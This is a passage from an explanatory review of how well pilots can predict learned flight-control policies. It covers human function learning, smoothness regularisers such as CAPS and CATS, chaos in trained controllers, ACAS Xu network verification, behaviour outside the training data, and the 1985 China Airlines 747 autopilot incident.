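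In another experiment, Schulz and colleagues asked 36 people to draw the missing stretches of curves, then compared the drawings with the predictions of three statistical models. In gaps between visible points, a model based only on smoothness came as close to the drawings as one based on simple parts. Their average distances were 56 and 58 on the plot's scale, compared with 87 for the flexible model. This supports the idea that people fill gaps in their experience by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly, although it does not show how accurate the drawings were. Past the visible points, the model based on simple parts came closest.

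*Précis for “Towards a unifying theory of generalization”* (Schulz, 2018) describes a later experiment in which people saw an input, predicted the output and then learned the correct answer, as a pilot might over many flights. They learned functions built from simple parts more easily than functions that were not. A designer who wants a predictable policy might therefore aim for a simple shape as well as a small L. The rule "three feet per minute for every foot above the target, up to 1,500" has such a shape, but training a network for reward does not particularly favour simple shapes.

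The same summary reports that people may not make full use of smoothness. When searching for high rewards among many options, they behaved as if each result revealed less about neighbouring options than it did. Simulations suggested that this caution often improves performance, but it might also make a pilot hesitate to rely on a remembered case that was similar enough to predict correctly from.

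### The problem of many inputs

A pilot can remember enough cases to cover one input. Suppose a policy levels off over the last 500 ft and the pilot remembers one case from the middle of each 50 ft band. When L is 3, these ten cases keep ε within 75 ft per minute.

If airspeed also affects the command, the pilot needs ten airspeeds at each of the ten heights, or 100 cases. With d inputs and k values per input, the pilot needs k^d cases.

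| Inputs | Cases needed at ten per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 |

Six inputs is realistic, since the altitude-keeping network in *FALCON-S* receives at least that many. A pilot who saw one new case every minute would need about 16,700 hours to see a million, roughly 1.5 times the average flying time of the captains in the study by Mauro and colleagues.

A pilot who remembers fewer cases will predict less accurately. Three cases per input would reduce the total to 729, but the nearest remembered height could be 83 ft away. With L = 3, that allows an error of 250 ft per minute from height alone. Errors from different inputs can also add up. If each of the six inputs could contribute 75 ft per minute, the total error could reach 450 ft per minute, even for a pilot who remembered all million cases.

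A pilot could try to learn how the inputs combine instead of remembering cases, but people can keep track of only a few interacting quantities. Participants in *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) interpreted graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. They were slower and less accurate with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing, so the researchers put the limit at about four.

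In a statement from the University of Queensland (2005), Halford's team warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and so make the wrong decision. They thought this was most likely under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances, both of which occur in a cockpit.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 1,250 people, most of whom guessed what prices a computer model would predict for New York apartments. Some saw a model with two inputs and others a model with eight. Within each group, half saw the formula and half saw only the model's outputs. Everyone first practised on ten apartments.

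People who saw the two-input formula guessed most accurately, while those who saw the eight-input formula guessed least accurately, worse than people who saw no formula. A repeat with 750 people gave the same result. The formulas were weighted sums, so they were as smooth as a function can be and their inputs did not interact, but showing eight inputs was enough to make the rule hard to predict. The participants had only a few minutes of practice, so trained pilots would probably do better, but pilots would also have to predict a less regular rule.

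### When a few inputs are enough

The number of inputs matters less if most of them barely affect the command. If a pilot ignores an input, the resulting error in predicting the command is at most that input's Lipschitz constant multiplied by the range over which the input varies. If the commanded descent rate changed by 2 ft per minute for each knot of airspeed, and the airspeed stayed within a range of 30 knots, a pilot who ignored airspeed would be wrong by no more than 60 ft per minute. With five such inputs, the combined error could reach 300 ft per minute.

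A policy is also easier to learn if the effects of its inputs simply add up. Kruschel and colleagues studied models of this type, which have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each input has its own curve, so a person can learn the curves one at a time. With six inputs and ten cases for each, a person would learn about 60 cases instead of a million combinations. A neural network for flight control does not normally have this form, because the right response to a height error may depend on airspeed. A designer could require this form, but the controller would probably perform somewhat worse.

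Mode logic reduces the number of inputs a pilot has to consider. A pilot who sees that vertical speed mode is active knows to leave the selected altitude out of the prediction until altitude capture begins. A small Lipschitz constant L limits the effect of each input, but the pilot can't tell from it which inputs to ignore.

Pilots may still be able to predict a policy with many inputs during routine flying. In an ordinary descent, pitch, thrust and airspeed vary together in a familiar way, so the pilot meets only a small fraction of the million combinations. After enough descents, the pilot may need only the height above the target to predict what comes next.

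The apartment experiment shows how such a shortcut can fail. The researchers chose ten ordinary apartments for which the two-input and eight-input models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, but the models disagreed about a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. Similarly, a pilot who has learned to predict descents from height alone could be right for years and then wrong when the aircraft is unusually slow or has ice on its wings.

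## How smooth are learned controllers when measured?

A pilot can rely on remembered cases only if the policy's Lipschitz constant is small, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it small. Trained policies often send commands that jump back and forth many times a second, which is called action oscillation. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV (2023)* reports that trained quadrotor controllers often produce oscillations that real hardware can't follow. The motors may draw more power, overheat or fail.

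### Why ordinary training allows oscillation

A reward function usually scores what the aircraft does, not how the controls move. Suppose a drone needs 50% thrust to hover. One policy holds 50%, while another alternates between 40% and 60% a hundred times a second. The drone's inertia smooths out the alternating thrust, so both policies hold nearly the same height and earn nearly the same reward.

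The fault also appears without complicated physics. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to move a point to a goal. Each policy received the gap between the point and the goal as input, and the point moved by exactly the amount commanded, so the best rule was to command the gap. The trained policies instead came close to bang-bang control, and the point jittered around the goal. The team suspects that policies that oscillate early in training get stuck in that behavior.

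Penalizing abrupt commands in the reward doesn't always make a controller smooth. Neuroflight, an earlier learned drone controller, still sent noisy commands to the motors of a real drone even though its rewards had been heavily tuned for smoothness. One likely reason is that many training algorithms improve the policy using a learned estimate of future reward rather than the reward itself, and errors in that estimate can hide a small penalty.

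### A smoothing penalty, term by term

Mysore's team therefore applied the penalty to the network's commands themselves. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), trains the policy to maximise

J − λ_T·L_T − λ_S·L_S

J is the ordinary training objective. The other two terms are

L_T = |π(x_t) − π(x_{t+1})|

L_S = |π(x_t) − π(x̄_t)|

L_T compares the command at one time step with the command at the next. If a policy commands a descent of 1,500 ft per minute and then 1,485, L_T is 15. L_S compares the command in the actual situation, x_t, with the command in x̄_t, the same situation with small random errors added. If a 10 ft error in height changes the command by 30 ft per minute, L_S is 30. The designer uses the weights λ_T and λ_S to set how much task performance to give up for each kind of smoothness.

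L_T therefore measures smoothness over time, within one flight, and L_S measures smoothness across neighbouring situations.

Sensor noise makes the second kind matter even within one flight. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a bound. If G is the set of slopes of the command with respect to each input, and ε is the sensor error, then

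|da/dt| ≤ |G·dx/dt| + |G|·|dε/dt|

The left side is how fast the command changes. The first term on the right comes from the aircraft's real motion and depends only on the slopes in the direction of that motion. The second term comes from noise, which can push the readings in any direction, so it depends on the steepest slope.

### What smoothing did to a real drone

To compare policies, Mysore and colleagues split each command signal into its frequencies and calculated

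Sm = (2 / (n·f_s)) · Σ M_i·f_i

where M_i is the strength of the signal at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the sampling rate. Rapid, large movements give a high score. Scores for different tasks aren't comparable.

They then flew a quadrotor whose controller had to match the rotation rates a pilot requested. The oscillation scores in the table are multiplied by 1,000.

| Controller | Average error, degrees per second | Current, amps | Oscillation score |
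|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Penalty over time only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Penalty across neighbouring situations only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS reduced the oscillation score by 96% and the current draw by 79%, but the drone followed its pilot less accurately. The conventional controller was more accurate than either and far smoother than Neuroflight. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CAPS's smoothness penalties, because the CAPS policies also had simpler rewards, and the Neuroflight figures come from its single best policy while the CAPS figures are averages over ten policies.

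Simulation poorly predicted how smooth some policies would be in flight. The policies trained with only the penalty over time scored 0.056 in simulation but 1.10 on the drone, about 20 times as much. Smoothness measured in a simulator is therefore a poor guide to smoothness on an aircraft unless the simulator reproduces the aircraft's sensor noise and other imperfections.

Smoothing a trained network's output with a filter, instead of changing the network itself, can make control worse. Mysore's team tried several filters on a well-trained policy for the moving-point task. Some caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned how the point responds to commands, and filtering changed that response.

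### The 2026 methods

Later methods try to smooth commands without losing performance. They differ mainly in which situations must get similar commands. CAPS picks neighbouring situations at random, so it may enforce similar commands where different ones are needed.

ASAP, the method in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, treats situations as neighbours if they could have followed from the same previous situation. It also penalises sudden changes in how fast the command is changing. Across six simulated tasks, ASAP reduced oscillation by an average of 43.3% with the PPO training algorithm and 27.9% with the SAC algorithm. It mostly preserved performance, but a one-legged hopping robot trained with PPO scored about 7% lower. According to the paper, this happened because the penalty smoothed commands where the robot needed to change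 them quickly.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, repaired an older penalty called L2C2, which had barely smoothed anything. They found three faults:

- In tasks with many inputs, the penalty almost always had close to its minimum weight.
- Its measure of the difference between two sets of commands levelled off when the difference was large, so training had no signal to reduce it.
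- It averaged over situations, so a few very abrupt responses could survive among many smooth ones.

The last fault matters most for prediction, because the Lipschitz constant depends on the single most abrupt response. The redesigned penalty, which gives extra weight to the worst cases, made commands smoother in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and performance fell in only one. In a separate test, a four-legged robot rewarded for speed performed worse as the smoothing grew stronger.

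The pair also trained a real four-legged robot. With the new penalty, it followed speed commands about as accurately as without one and used less energy. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot fell over with the ordinary policy but kept walking with the smoothed one.

Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, instead drops the penalty across neighbouring situations and keeps only the penalty over time. It raises the penalty's weight steadily from zero during training, so the policy can learn the task before it has to be smooth. Oscillation fell by an average of 63.2% across five tasks and two algorithms, and the average task score didn't fall in any of the ten combinations. The gradual increase seems to matter. A four-legged robot trained with SAC scored 2,572 with the full weight applied from the start, 4,251 with the gradual increase and 3,656 with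 no smoothing.

They also retested earlier methods under the same conditions. The table gives changes relative to a policy with no smoothing, for the hopping robot trained with PPO and the four-legged robot trained with SAC. It includes the original L2C2 but not the redesign.

| Method | Hopping robot: oscillation | Hopping robot: task score | Four-legged robot: oscillation | Four-legged robot: task score |
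|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | −59% | −8% | −1% | −5% |
| L2C2 (original) | +29% | +2% | 0% | −20% |
| ASAP | −62% | +5% | −40% | −2% |
| CATS | −81% | +13% | −76% | +16% |

The reductions in oscillation under CATS are too large to be chance, but most of the differences in task scores could be due to chance because the scores varied so much between training runs. The percentage reductions also depend on who runs the test. For the hopping robot with PPO, the ASAP paper reports an 89.5% reduction, while Ahn's team measured 62%.

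None of these simulated robots flies. The task closest to flight is landing a small spacecraft, where CATS reduced oscillation by 54% with SAC but only 7% with PPO. The strongest hardware evidence comes from a robot arm that had to stay within 10 cm of a target for one second. In simulation, it succeeded in every trial with or without smoothing. The real arm succeeded in 8% of trials without smoothing, 50% with CAPS and 72% with CATS.

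### What CATS proves about penalties over time

Ahn and colleagues proved that a smoothness penalty over time also affects the controller's commands in some neighbouring situations. Researchers had assumed it did not, because the penalty compares commands only along the path the aircraft takes.

Suppose situations u and v can both lead to the same next situation, s′. The penalty pulls the commands in u and v towards the command in s′, and therefore towards each other, even though it doesn't directly penalize the difference between them.

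To make this exact, let T be the average squared change in command from one step to the next. Let S be the average squared difference between the commands in two situations chosen at random from those that lead to the same next one. For any fixed s′, that average squared difference is twice the variance of the commands. The variance is never larger than the average squared distance from any fixed value, including the command in s′. Averaging over all s′ gives

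S ≤ 2T

If a policy's commanded descent rate typically changes by 10 ft per minute at each step, T is 100 and S is at most 200. The commanded rates in two situations with a shared successor then typically differ by no more than about 14 ft per minute.

The proof doesn't cover neighbouring situations that lead to different next situations. Ahn's team expected close neighbours usually to lead to the same one, and tested this by adding noise to the inputs. CATS policies were about as insensitive to noise as several methods that penalise such sensitivity directly, except for the spacecraft lander trained with SAC.

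The bound would give no protection in a head-on encounter with another aircraft. The policy might command a climb at 1,500 ft per minute from 1 ft above the other aircraft and an equal descent from 1 ft below it. If the aircraft responds at once, a tenth of a second later it is 3.5 ft above in the first case and 3.5 ft below in the second. The two cases share no next situation, so the policy could have a small T and still jump at the boundary. The bound is also an average, so it could miss a rare jump even where situations share next situations.

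### Smooth commands can produce unpredictable paths

Even a smooth command rule with no jumps can produce a path that nobody can predict for long. Suppose a system's state is a number x between 0 and 1, and each command u is added to it. Take the policy

u = 3x − 4x²

The controller's graph is a simple curve with a Lipschitz constant of 5. The next state is x + u, or 4x(1 − x), a textbook example of chaos. A small difference between two starting points doubles at each step on average, so two runs that start 0.0001 apart are no more alike after about 13 steps than two unrelated runs.

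The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures this growth. If two runs start a tiny distance d₀ apart and are d_t apart after t steps, the exponent is the long-run value of

λ = (1/t)·ln(d_t / d₀)

as d₀ shrinks towards zero. When λ is negative, nearby runs converge. When it is positive, they separate exponentially. Chaos is the case where runs separate in this way but stay within a limited region.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the exponent λ for policies trained with three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks. They trained each algorithm three times on each task and tracked small disturbances for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. With no controller acting, λ was zero in every task, so any nonzero value came from the policies.

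SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents in three simple tasks: moving a point, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even in these tasks. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running robot. Changing the walker's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps. The SAC and TD3 networks used the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU, so their command rules had no jumps or corners.

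With Dreamer V3, the walking task had an exponent of 0.1614. A difference of 0.0001 then takes about

ln(1 / 0.0001) / 0.1614 ≈ 57 steps

to grow to 1, if it grows at the average rate throughout. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would add only about 14 steps. Better instruments therefore do little to extend a prediction of a chaotic system.

Young and Pugeault also added a training penalty for diverging paths. The penalty lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks but made it negative in only one. For walking, the exponent fell to 0.1405, which extends the 57 steps to about 66. The 2026 smoothing studies measured commands, task scores and sensitivity to noise, so a good smoothness score in them doesn't show that nearby paths stay together.

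Some aspects of a chaotic system can still be predictable. With Dreamer V3, the walker's standing task had the highest exponent of all, 0.1688, yet the policy earned 973 of a possible 1,000 points. An observer could safely predict that the robot would remain standing, but not the exact position of its knees. Similarly, a pilot might be able to predict that an aircraft will stay near 5,000 ft, but not each small pitch movement. Chaos would be more serious if it affected which way the aircraft turned.

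Young and Pugeault tested no aircraft, and the walking results probably don't carry over directly. A walker's feet repeatedly strike the ground, and a slight difference in timing can change the next step. Holding an altitude is more like balancing the pole, where the reward favours staying in one place and SAC and TD3 made nearby paths converge. The Dreamer V3 results are a reason not to assume that a learned flight controller would do the same, but engineers could check by making the same measurement in an ordinary simulator.

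### Collision-avoidance networks in aviation

The most thoroughly checked neural networks in aviation come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which is too large for much avionics hardware. Researchers then trained networks totalling less than 3 MB to imitate the table.

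The networks choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Each network gives every advisory a score, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The output is discrete, unlike that of a continuous policy, but the scores vary continuously with the inputs. The system has a switching boundary where two advisories tie for the lowest score.

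There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The previous advisory helps select the network, so it acts as a mode that the operator could see.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks. It searches the on-off combinations of the ReLU units, ruling out most of them without checking each one. It either finds an input that makes the statement false or proves that none exists. Testing can't prove this, because even 1.5 million simulated encounters leave some inputs untested.

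The program showed how much the networks' advice depends on their previous advisory. The team expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was more than nine nautical miles away and much slower. The program found inputs that broke this rule in 35 of the networks. The team accepted this because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advisory. An operator who looked only at the aircraft's positions might expect no turn, but could predict better by also considering the last advisory.

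Katz's team then tested whether small input changes could alter one network's advisory at five arbitrary points. At three points, changing every input by up to 0.1 could not alter it. At the other two, changes of up to 0.05 could, but changes of up to 0.025 could not. The same limit applies to distances, angles and speeds, so these sizes don't translate directly into feet or degrees.

Five points are too few to show how much of the network is sensitive, but each proof covers every input in the neighbourhood of its point. The slowest proof took about four hours. The team could prove a similar guarantee for all inputs at once only for small networks.

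Some of the proofs could help an operator more directly. One showed that a particular network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. An instructor could teach that as a rule, although no engineer wrote it into the network. Another check found a case where the network advised something other than continuing the turn or declaring the conflict over after a weak left turn with a large vertical separation. This disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain it.

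### What later checks added

Verification has become faster and more informative. The original checks on the ACAS Xu networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026) (2026)* still used these networks, with 186 checks limited to 116 seconds each. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation (2026)* calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability of an unsafe output, rather than only checking whether one exists.

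These checks each cover a single decision, but a collision can result from a series of decisions that each look acceptable. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore examined the whole encounter. They started from every situation in which the two aircraft were at the same height and within 500 ft of each other, then worked backwards one second at a time. At each step, they ran the networks to see which earlier situations would have produced the advisory that led there. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid to keep the number of cases finite.

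If such a chain reached back to more than 60,760 ft, where the system first becomes active, the networks had steered the aircraft from a safe distance into a collision. Bak and Tran found such chains and confirmed that the original networks, without rounding, also failed. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed. An operator could have predicted every advisory correctly and still not foreseen that the sequence would end in a collision. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe.

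Recent proposals go back to preserving the table's exact entries. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks that matched at least 97% of the table's entries for simplified versions of the system, then stored the remaining entries separately. Together, the networks and stored entries give the table's answer at every grid point, but checking those points doesn't cover the situations between them. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, use no network and compress the table without loss into a structure of yes-or-no decisions. They note that the logic used in operation still relies on certified tables, and that neural networks introduce errors and make verification harder.

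## What happens near the edge of the training data?

Tests and proofs cover a stated range of inputs, and an aircraft in service can leave that range, so its pilot needs to know where the controller stops being reliable and how close the aircraft is to that point. A learned policy normally shows neither. Conventional autopilots don't always show their limits either, and one airliner fell more than 30,000 ft after its autopilot reached a limit without the crew noticing.

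### Why training leaves gaps

Training adjusts a policy to raise its average score over the situations it meets. If p(x) is how often situation x comes up, and s(x, u) is the score for giving command u there, then training roughly maximises

J = Σ p(x)·s(x, π(x))

A situation that never comes up in training has p(x) = 0, so the policy's command there has no effect on J. Two policies that give the same commands throughout training and different commands everywhere else get the same score, so training does not favor the better one.

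The network still returns a command when a situation is new. It keeps no list of the situations in its training data, so unless a designer adds a separate check, nothing marks the command as a guess.

A smooth policy can't change its command much just past the edge of its training data, but the correct command may change much faster there. An aircraft below its target altitude normally climbs when the nose comes up, but below a certain airspeed the wing stalls, and raising the nose further deepens the stall. A policy trained without stalls might keep raising the nose even a few knots below the speed at which it should start lowering it. Such errors also compound, since each one can take the aircraft further from the situations covered in training.

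A pilot may not be able to tell from any single instrument that the aircraft is at the edge of the training data. Suppose training included flights at 41,000 ft and flights at 220 knots, but none at both. A pilot flying at that height and speed would see two ordinary readings, even though the combination was new to the controller. A controller with six inputs has 15 pairs and 20 groups of three inputs where such a gap could occur.

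### What drones lose outside their training, and what they keep

Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026), in *Flying on Imagination*, measured the loss for quadrotors that use a depth camera to steer around five tall obstacles in a simulated room. One policy trained with the obstacles in fixed positions, and another with new positions on every flight, spread evenly around the room. The table gives the share of 200 test flights that succeeded.

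| Test room | Trained on one layout | Trained on varied layouts |
|---|---|---|
| The one fixed layout | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Five obstacles in varied positions | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten obstacles in random positions | 54.5% | 72.0% |

The middle row is the fairest test of the edge of the training data, because only the obstacles' positions changed. That change raised the first policy's crash rate from 0.5% to 27%. Ten obstacles are also harder to avoid than five, which probably explains part of the drop in the last row, since the policy with varied training lost about 20 points there too.

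The policy trained on one layout did slightly better than the other policy in the room where it was trained. An operator who had watched both policies only in that room would have had no reason to distrust the single-layout policy. On a real quadrotor, both policies succeeded in a setting much like the simulation. When the researchers changed the corridor's shape and the type of obstacle, only the single-layout policy failed.

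Learned controllers can keep working outside their training range. *MAVEN* (2026) describes a real quadrotor that flew fast and safely with a 70% thrust loss, although its policy had trained with losses of only up to 50%. The network by Eschmann and colleagues flew a quadrotor with a mixture of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers, even though its training had included no quadrotors with mismatched propellers.

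A learned policy can also perform better than a hand-written controller outside its training range. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Al Tasim and Sun (2026) trained a policy in simulated winds of up to 12 m/s and tested it at 13 to 15 m/s. Its tracking error was 1.30 m, while that of a conventional controller reached 5.19 m. But the test conditions may have been less new to the policy than the wind speeds suggest, because those speeds are measured 10 m above the ground and the simulated wind grows stronger with height, up to a cap of 20 m/s. With a moderate increase (a shear exponent of 0.2), a 12 m/s wind reaches 19 m/s at a height of 100 m. A 15 m/s wind would reach 24 m/s there, but the cap limits it to 20 m/s.

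The difference between these cases may depend on whether the new situation needs a stronger correction or a different one. A drone with a weak motor probably needs the same kind of correction at 70% loss as at 50%, only more of it, while an obstacle in a new place can require a turn in the other direction. This explanation is a guess from a few studies. It would not help an operator find the point where a stronger correction of the same kind stops working, since a safe flight at 70% loss is only weak evidence of a safe flight at 80%.

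Designers don't always look for that point. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation* (2026) describes a quadrotor controller that adapts to wind and payload as it flies. The paper lists as a limitation that the method does not consider disturbances outside the training range, and it suggests adding a module to detect them. Such a detector could trigger a switch to a backup controller, which would add a mode.

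### People extrapolate in straight lines

When a pilot hasn't seen how the policy behaves in a new situation, they have to predict it from what the policy did in familiar ones. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments on how people make this kind of prediction. Participants typically saw one number, predicted a second, and learned the relation between them over many examples. They then made predictions for values far from any in the examples.

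Most people extrapolated in a straight line, and they favoured lines that rise and pass through zero. When the examples came from a quadratic curve, the average prediction fell between the true curve and a straight line through the nearest examples, so people noticed the bend but allowed for too little of it.

Another experiment in the review used chains of learners, in which each person's answers became the next person's examples. Whether the first examples formed a rising line, a falling line, a U-shape or random points, the chains tended to end with a rising line through zero. Pilots who learn from other pilots how a controller behaves might similarly lose the exceptions, though flight instructors also have manuals to correct them.

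Whether a straight line is a good guess about a network depends on details the pilot can't see. Suppose training covered only the last 300 ft above the selected altitude, and the policy learned to descend at 5 ft per minute for every foot of height. The three networks in this table all fit that training closely. (The numbers are illustrative. The middle network is the two-unit ReLU example used earlier, and the last one computes 6,000·tanh(e/1,200), where e is the height above the target.)

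| Height above target | Straight line, or a ReLU network with no further switch | ReLU network with a switch at 300 ft | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ft | 750 ft per minute | 750 | 746 |
| 300 ft | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,470 |
| 600 ft | 3,000 | 1,500 | 2,773 |
| 1,200 ft | 6,000 | 1,500 | 4,570 |

As the input to a ReLU network moves steadily in one direction, units switch on or off at only a limited number of points. Beyond the last of these, the output follows an exactly straight line. A pilot who extends the slope from the cases nearest the edge of the training range will therefore predict the output correctly, provided no unit switches outside that range. The prediction fails if a unit does switch there, if the network uses tanh units, which level off, or if the designer clips the inputs, as in *FALCON-S*.

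Pilots have one advantage over the participants, who had no story or context to help them. An airline pilot knows that a routine descent at 6,000 ft per minute is absurd and would expect some limit, though perhaps not the right one.

A pilot can also predict the command correctly and still be in danger. In the stall example, a pilot might expect the policy to keep raising the nose because it always has when the aircraft was low. The pilot would be right about the command but would misjudge how the aircraft would respond, and the command itself would be wrong for a stall.

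### Learning when to overrule an AI

An operator can avoid extrapolating by learning where the automation fails and taking over there. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn an AI's error boundary, the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

Workers recruited online played a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin advised whether it was defective. The worker could accept the advice or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. If p is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting earns on average

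4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

so it pays only when p is above 80%. The researchers assigned the defects at random, which meant that workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

The team varied the complexity of the rule that determined when Marvin failed. Under a simple rule, Marvin failed on objects that were, for example, red and square. Under a more complex one, it failed on objects that were either red and square or small and circular. Workers scored higher with the simple rule. Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible rules to consider.

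To vary consistency, the team changed how reliably Marvin followed the rule.

| Chance of error where the rule applies | Chance of error elsewhere | What workers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Decisions improved towards 100% correct |
| 85% | 0% | Improved, with more difficulty |
| 70% | 0% | Improved, but workers often rejected correct advice |
| 85% | 15% | Stayed near 50% correct |

The payoffs partly explain the last result, which looks bad because a worker who knew the rule would have been right about 85% of the time. Where the rule did not apply, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its advice earned only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other conditions. Workers who gave up and computed every answer therefore lost very little. The experiment was also small, with 25 workers in each condition, and the team discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as likely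 spam, which would make learning look better than it was.

Marvin gave bad advice on small circles. One worker accepted it on a small red circle, then learned to overrule Marvin on those. The worker lost several more times on small blue circles before learning to overrule Marvin on those too. After another mistake on a red one, the worker apparently realised that colour didn't matter, and made few errors after about the 45th object. Each of these mistakes lost the worker 16 cents. A pilot can't learn a controller's limits through such small losses, and may fly for years without reaching those limits.

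Bansal's team point out that a machine's errors can look random to a person who sees fewer features than the machine does. This is the hardest condition, and it may also be the most realistic one for a learned flight policy. For example, a policy might fail only at a particular combination of speed, weight and ice, but always fail there. A pilot who can't see the ice would see the policy fail on some approaches and fly well on others that looked identical.

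There seems to be no direct replication of the study. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. The closest recent experiment is probably *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five wrong. The errors fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

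More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between tools that failed on easy diagrams (23 cents) and tools that failed on hard ones (25 cents). This is consistent with Bansal's result, because "fails on the simple ones" is as easy a rule to learn as "fails on the complex ones". It suggests that people can tolerate a tool that fails in unexpected places if they can see where those places are, but bids measure willingness to use a tool, not whether people could predict its next error.

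Two other studies suggest how much a warning might help. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether it was right. They learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. An imperfect display of a policy's confidence could therefore still be useful, although these participants learned the right answer after every trial, which pilots seldom do. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing people an AI's confidence improved their sense of when to trust it but hardly improved their decisions, possibly because people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases. Severe icing may likewise be hard for both the policy and the pilot who takes over.

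### An autopilot at its limit

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board was cruising at 41,000 ft, northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. The remaining engines pushed the aircraft to the right. Pilots normally correct this mainly with the rudder, which the autopilot could not control. The autopilot used only the ailerons and spoilers to keep the wings level, and it could turn the control wheel no further than about 23 degrees.

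The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), from the US accident investigation board, show what happened next.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | About 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
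| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right |

The autopilot took more than a minute to use up its remaining control, while the wings stayed almost level. When the autopilot reached its limit, the bank angle looked the same as it had half a minute earlier. The aircraft then began rolling to the right, slowly at first.

The captain, watching the airspeed fall, disconnected the autopilot at 10:14:50 to lower the nose faster, and only then noticed the roll. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, where the crew lost track of which way was up. They regained control at about 9,500 ft. Large pieces of the tail had broken off, and two people were seriously injured.

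The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It said an experienced 747 captain should have known that the autopilot could not use the rudder. It also concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

The crew had no false belief about the mode that would have explained the roll, so this was not mode confusion. The annunciator would have shown the same mode with the wheel at 7 degrees as at the limit, because an annunciator shows which rule the autopilot is following, not how much control it has left.

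Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed missing feedback, not automation itself. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the aircraft to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, and the crew would have looked for the reason.

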